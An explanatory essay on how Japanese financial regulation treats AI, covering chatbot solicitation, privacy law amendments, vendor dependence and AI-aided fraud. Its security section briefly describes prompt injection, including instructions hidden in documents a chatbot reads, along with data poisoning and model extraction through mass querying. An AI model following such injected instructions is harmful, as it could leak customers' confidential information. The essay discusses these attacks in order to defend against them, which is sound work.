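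If a customer asks what an investment trust is and a chatbot explains it, the chatbot is probably just providing information. One that studies a customer's holdings, names a fund and urges the customer to buy it looks very much like a salesperson. The difficult cases are in between, such as when a customer asks for suitable funds and the chatbot ranks three. In *AI時代の金融商品取引規制*, 安野 (2026) argues that the boundaries between information, advice and solicitation may blur further as AI shows each customer different products.

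The FSA asks firms to first specify what the system is for, how they will use it and how it will approach customers. If new issues emerge, the FSA may consider how strongly the AI influences investors and how far sales staff are involved. It does not say whether less staff involvement would make a finding of solicitation more or less likely. If it made one less likely, a firm could reduce its duties by automating the whole sale, which would contradict the FSA's technology-neutral position. A firm would be safer treating any personalised product recommendation as solicitation.

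Brokers have to consider whether a product suits the customer, and 安野 asks whether it is enough for AI to infer the customer's risk tolerance from past trades and searches. Brokers also have to explain products properly, which is harder to check when the system writes a new explanation for every customer.

If an AI agent trades for a customer who confirms each order, 安野 considers the trades to be basically the customer's own decisions. If the customer gives general instructions and the agent chooses and makes trades itself, the firm that deploys the agent may be providing discretionary investment management, a separate regulated business. In either case, 安野 argues that the firm is responsible to the customer.

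In April 2026, the FSA invited members of the Japan Securities Dealers Association to consult it if they had concerns about risk management or regulation. The solicitation question is a good reason for a firm planning a chatbot that recommends products to consult the FSA before launch. The FSA could help other firms by publishing anonymised answers, starting with the case of the chatbot that ranks three funds on request.

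## Customer data, cyberattacks and reliance on outside vendors

Most financial firms cannot build a large language model, so they use an outside vendor's. To have the model summarise a customer's complaint, a bank usually has to send the complaint to the vendor's system. The vendor then holds customer data, and a security flaw or an outage at the vendor can affect the bank too. The FSA discusses privacy, security and vendors under separate headings in Version 1.1, but a firm decides much of how it will handle all three when it signs the vendor's contract.

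### Personal data in training and prompts

When the FSA asked firms what generative AI had made harder, they named personal data protection most often. They were unsure how the Act on the Protection of Personal Information applies to training on customer data, prompts that contain customer data, outsourced development and vendors with servers abroad. Version 1.1 sets out how experts at the 2025 forum answered these questions. Their views do not bind the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission.

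Firms wanted to know whether they had to list training AI among the purposes for which they use customers' information. The experts pointed to the Commission's guidance that a firm need not list processing data into statistics as a purpose. By analogy, a firm may not always have to list training AI either. The analogy is weaker for language models because they can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, whereas a statistic such as an average account balance reveals nothing about any one customer.

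The experts considered the use of the finished model on a customer separately, asking whether the customer could reasonably expect it. They thought customers often could if the firm used a chatbot, which they can see, or software that only automates work the firm already did. A bank that began analysing callers' voices for signs of money trouble would find this test much harder to meet.

When a firm includes customer data in a prompt, the vendor normally becomes a contractor that the firm has to supervise, because the vendor's system processes the data to produce an answer. Before signing, the firm should check that the vendor will not use the data for further training without the firm's instructions. Running the model on the firm's own equipment gives it more control over where the data goes, but as Yokota points out, this does not by itself prevent unauthorised access.

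A firm that outsources development and hands over personal data must also supervise the contractor. The Personal Information Protection Commission says this means choosing a suitable contractor, signing a proper contract and keeping track of how the contractor handles the data.

The law sets extra conditions for transferring data to a "third party in a foreign country", so the experts looked first at where the vendor is located. If a Japanese vendor stores a bank's data on its servers in Singapore, the servers' location alone does not mean the bank has given the data to a foreign company. A bank using an American vendor still has to check whether the transfer rule applies, even if the servers are in Tokyo. The server's location matters for security because the firm has to consider the legal and other conditions in the country where the data is stored.

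Firms reported precautions such as warnings to all staff, written limits on what vendors may do with data, and logs that help trace an incident. The forum also heard about privacy-enhancing technologies such as federated learning, which lets several firms train a shared model without pooling their raw data.

### The privacy law amendment of July 2026

When the FSA published Version 1.1, the government was considering an amendment to let firms obtain sensitive information without consent if they used it only for statistics and similar general analysis. The FSA said it would consider how to respond if the amendment passed.

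The Diet passed a revised privacy law on 10 July 2026. According to a Jiji Press report carried by Tuoi Tre News, *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026), the law lets businesses collect and share personal data without consent solely for statistical analysis and AI development. The exemption covers criminal records, race and medical history, which some opposition parties had asked to leave out.

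The Commission explained in October that to use the exemption, firms sharing data will have to publish their names, describe the AI development, and agree in writing that the data is only for that purpose. The recipient may not use the data for anything else or pass it on, and the resulting model must not retain a link to particular people. Parliamentary committees also asked the government to consider the risk that a model could identify someone or infer sensitive facts about them.

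Banks that want to train a fraud detection model on their combined records could benefit from the exemption. But it covers building the model, not using it to make decisions about individuals, such as blocking a customer's payment. The exemption also will not help with most everyday prompts, such as a request to summarize one customer's complaint, because they do not produce statistics.

The part of the amendment that matters more for those prompts expressly forbids a contractor to handle data beyond what the entrusted work requires, with narrow exceptions such as emergencies. Until now, the law has relied mainly on firms to supervise their contractors, and the Commission found that some contractors had used data for their own purposes anyway. Under the amended law, a vendor that trained its next model on a bank's prompts without permission could be breaking the law as well as its contract.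 According to PwC's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026), the law also covers foreign companies that handle information about people in Japan in connection with providing goods or services there.

Enforcement has been weak. In BUSINESS LAWYERS's *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), an interview held shortly before the amendment passed, the law professor Katsuya Uga said the Commission had issued only one emergency order in 20 years. The amendment makes orders easier to issue. It also introduces a financial penalty equal to the unlawful profit, but only for serious cases affecting more than 1,000 people. Because the penalty only takes back the profit, it is a weak deterrent for a company that expects to escape punishment.

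Firms cannot rely on the new rules yet. As 渡邉 notes in *令和8年改正個人情報保護法* (2026), some provisions of the amendment start on 17 January 2027. Most of it takes effect on a date to be set within two years of its promulgation on 17 July 2026. In October the Commission was still working out the detailed rules. Until the new rules apply, a bank's main protection is its contract with the vendor.

### A broker's recorded conversations

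The forum considered a securities firm that wants to use recorded customer conversations in an AI system to support its sales staff. The firm's IT subsidiary would build the system and needs the recordings to do so. Two securities rules apply, in addition to the privacy rules on contractors.

One rule restricts the exchange of customers' non-public information between brokers and related companies. If it applied in full, someone would have to remove such information from every recording before the subsidiary could start work. But the rule has an exception for information needed to maintain and manage computer systems, as long as the department doing that work has proper safeguards against leaks. The FSA says the accepted interpretation of "maintain and manage" already includes developing a system, so the broker does not necessarily have to remove the information first. The exception would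 not allow the subsidiary to use the recordings to sell its own services.

The other rule concerns unpublished company information that could give someone an unfair advantage in trading. If the finance director of a listed company mentions a planned takeover during a call, a data analyst who listens to the recording could buy shares before the announcement. Brokers must therefore take "necessary and appropriate" measures against unfair trading, and the Japan Securities Dealers Association's rules require them to keep such information from departments that do not need it.

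The FSA says that giving analysts access to the data does not automatically mean a broker's controls are inadequate. That depends on the facts, including what the data is for, how the firm will use it and how the firm manages it. This reading is sensible, because a team studying why customers hang up has little need for calls with finance directors, but a team testing whether the system can detect inside information may need them.

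The FSA's answer deals with the analysts, but the finished system could also spread the same information. If it searches past calls to prepare sales staff for meetings, it might show the takeover remark to someone advising another client. A broker could reduce both risks by leaving out calls with corporate clients unless the project needs them, recording who opens each file, and restricting the analysts' trading.

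### Leaks, attacks and unapproved tools

An employee can leak confidential information by pasting it into a prompt. Fukuoka and Yamamoto point out that this can breach a bank's duty of confidentiality or a non-disclosure agreement even if the text contains no personal data. They suggest that firms set internal rules on when to allow such prompts, and back those rules with systems that keep the information from leaving the firm. They do not think a complete ban is necessary.

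Most firms in the FSA's survey restricted what staff could enter into generative AI, and many ran it in a dedicated environment where they could manage inputs and outputs. Some were looking into software that automatically hides sensitive details. Firms said such software could not block everything, so they ultimately had to rely on staff training and rules.

Rules are little help if staff use outside AI services without permission, which the FSA thinks may become more common as AI spreads. The firm then has no contract with the vendor covering the data and may not know the data has left the firm. Giving staff an approved tool that is good enough for their work would probably do more to prevent this than another warning.

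Attackers can also target the AI system itself through prompt injection, in which they write instructions that a chatbot follows in place of the firm's own. These could make it malfunction or reveal confidential information. The attack is difficult to stop because a language model receives the firm's instructions and the customer's message together as text, and cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it should ignore. Attackers may also hide the instructions in a document that the system reads.

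In data poisoning, attackers corrupt a model's training data or internal parameters. They can also send a model a very large number of questions to work out how it functions and extract confidential information. A bank that rents a model usually cannot inspect the training data, so it depends on the vendor to notice if that data has been poisoned.

Some firms told the FSA that their existing IT controls were enough. Others disagreed, and one concern was that the safeguards on a generative AI chatbot could not completely stop hostile inputs. The second view is more convincing for any chatbot open to the public. Some attacks will succeed, so a firm should limit what the chatbot can access. For example, a chatbot cannot disclose account records if it has no access to them.

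The FSA recommends regular checks for weaknesses, including simulated attacks, and asks security teams to work with legal, compliance and model risk staff.

### Fraud against customers

Criminals can use generative AI to write fluent Japanese emails, imitate a person's voice or face, and forge identity documents. The FSA warns that existing identity checks may fail to detect such imitations. It also doubts whether banks' audit and compliance teams can keep up with the speed and skill of the fraud. Version 1.1 does not estimate how much people in Japan have lost to AI-aided fraud.

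Better identity checks will not stop every case, because a deceived customer may log in correctly and send the money themselves. Fukuoka and Yamamoto therefore recommend systems that detect unusual activity by customers who may have been tricked. For example, a bank could hold a large first payment to a new account and phone the customer. This works whether or not the criminal used AI.

Fraud can also harm more than its individual victims. The FSA notes that AI-generated fake news shared on social media could cause a bank run or a sudden fall in share prices.

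### Attacks and defenses in 2026

On 22 May 2026, after international warnings about AI-aided cyberattacks, the FSA and the Bank of Japan jointly called for short-term measures. According to *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026), regulators had concluded that human monitoring could not keep pace with AI-generated attacks. The FSA urged banks to put their resources where the risk was greatest and move towards "zero-trust" security, which continuously checks users and devices even inside the bank's network.

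Banks are using the same kind of AI to defend themselves. A week after the joint call, Jiji Press reported in Adnkronos' *Japan’s 3 Megabanks to Gain Access to OpenAI’s New AI Model* (2026) that MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and Mizuho Bank expected to get a new OpenAI model to strengthen their defenses. They also wanted Anthropic's Claude Mythos for the same purpose. By August, Amari reported that major Japanese financial institutions had secured access to Mythos.

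A model that finds hundreds of flaws in a bank's systems is useful only if the bank can repair them before attackers use them, since an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. Amari gives no figures for AI-aided attacks on Japanese banks or for how many flaws the banks have found with these models.

On 6 November 2026, the FSA warned users of financial institutions that a series of intrusions into online customer services and business systems had leaked customer information. The government adopted an emergency cybersecurity package the same day. The notice does not mention AI or identify the organisations affected, so it is not evidence that AI caused the breaches or that Japanese banks in particular were failing to protect their data.

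The breaches still make AI-aided fraud more dangerous. The FSA expects criminals to use the leaked information to write more convincing emails impersonating real companies and public bodies. With generative AI, they could tailor each message to its victim at very little cost. The FSA asked customers not to click carelessly on links in emails, not to reuse passwords, and to use a login method that resists phishing.

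Defensive AI also adds to banks' reliance on vendors. The most capable models come from a few American companies, which decide who may use them. OpenAI promised its specialised model only to selected Japanese banks. Regional banks may face the same attackers without the benefit of these models, unless the authorities or larger banks share what they find.

### Choosing a vendor and leaving one

Just over 40% of firms in the 2024 survey said choosing a suitable vendor was a problem, for both conventional and generative AI. Generative AI lacks settled performance measures, so suppliers are hard to compare. A small lender with no AI specialists may have to rely mostly on the vendor's own claims. The FSA says firms need staff who know enough about AI to judge whether a system suits their business.

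A firm can become locked in to a vendor, meaning that it is legally free to switch but finds switching too expensive. It may spend months preparing its documents, prompts and tests for one model, and would have to redo much of that work for another. Firms also told the FSA that outside development leaves the know-how and intellectual property with the vendor.

Some firms avoid this by building on open-source models. Others use several vendors' services, or write contracts that give them ownership of any model a vendor develops with their data. One firm set up a joint venture with a start-up to keep the knowledge within its group. Fukuoka and Yamamoto advise firms to plan for a vendor suspending or ending its service. Such a plan is of little use unless the firm has tested it, for example by running a call centre for a day without its AI assistant.

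Responsibility after an incident can be unclear because several companies may be involved. If a bank's chatbot reveals one customer's balance to another, the fault could lie in the vendor's model, the software that a contractor built around it, the cloud service, or the access permissions that the bank set. One firm told the FSA that each product needs its own division of responsibility. A contract can settle in advance who keeps the records, who investigates and who pays, but it does not relieve the bank of its duties to the customer.

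### When many firms depend on the same suppliers

The financial system can depend on too few vendors even if every bank manages its own vendor well. The Financial Stability Board's 2024 report on AI identified reliance on outside vendors and concentration among them as weaknesses that AI could make worse. A failure at one widely used vendor could interrupt services at many banks at once.

The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that cheaper models whose parameters anyone can download have since given firms more choice, but that some global technology companies now supply both the models and the computing infrastructure that runs them. A bank could therefore pay two AI companies and still depend on one cloud provider.

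The immediate danger appears limited. The FSB found that financial firms were adopting generative AI cautiously and apparently used it little in critical operations. If a drafting tool fails, staff can write the document themselves. The concern is that firms will move more important work onto the same few suppliers before anyone has measured that dependence.

Authorities are at an early stage of measuring how much financial firms rely on outside AI vendors. The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many respondents had asked firms whether they used AI from outside vendors, but only a few had asked how critical those systems were. Oezcan (2025), of the FSB's secretariat, said in a presentation that November that the FSB's position was that existing frameworks address many of the weaknesses,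 but more work is needed because of gaps in the data.

Rules for individual firms can reduce the damage from a vendor's failure, because a bank that can return to manual work or switch to another model will recover sooner. But each bank sees only its own contracts. If 50 banks name the same company as their backup, every plan may look sound until all 50 need it at once. No bank has much reason to choose a less capable vendor to make the whole system safer, and a small bank has little power to negotiate better terms.

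The FSA can gather information across firms in a way no bank can. In Version 1.1, it says it will take part in the FSB's discussions and consider what response is needed, but it does not propose to map which firms share vendors. It could ask firms to list the AI suppliers behind their important services, including the cloud provider behind each model, and publish the totals without naming the firms. It could then run a joint exercise in which the most widely used supplier fails. Neither step would require a special AI law or discourage a bank from experimenting with a drafting tool.

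Firms that use similar models may make similar trades, and the Financial Stability Board warns that such herd behavior could amplify price swings and risks to the financial system. Few of the authorities in its 2025 survey collected data on this.
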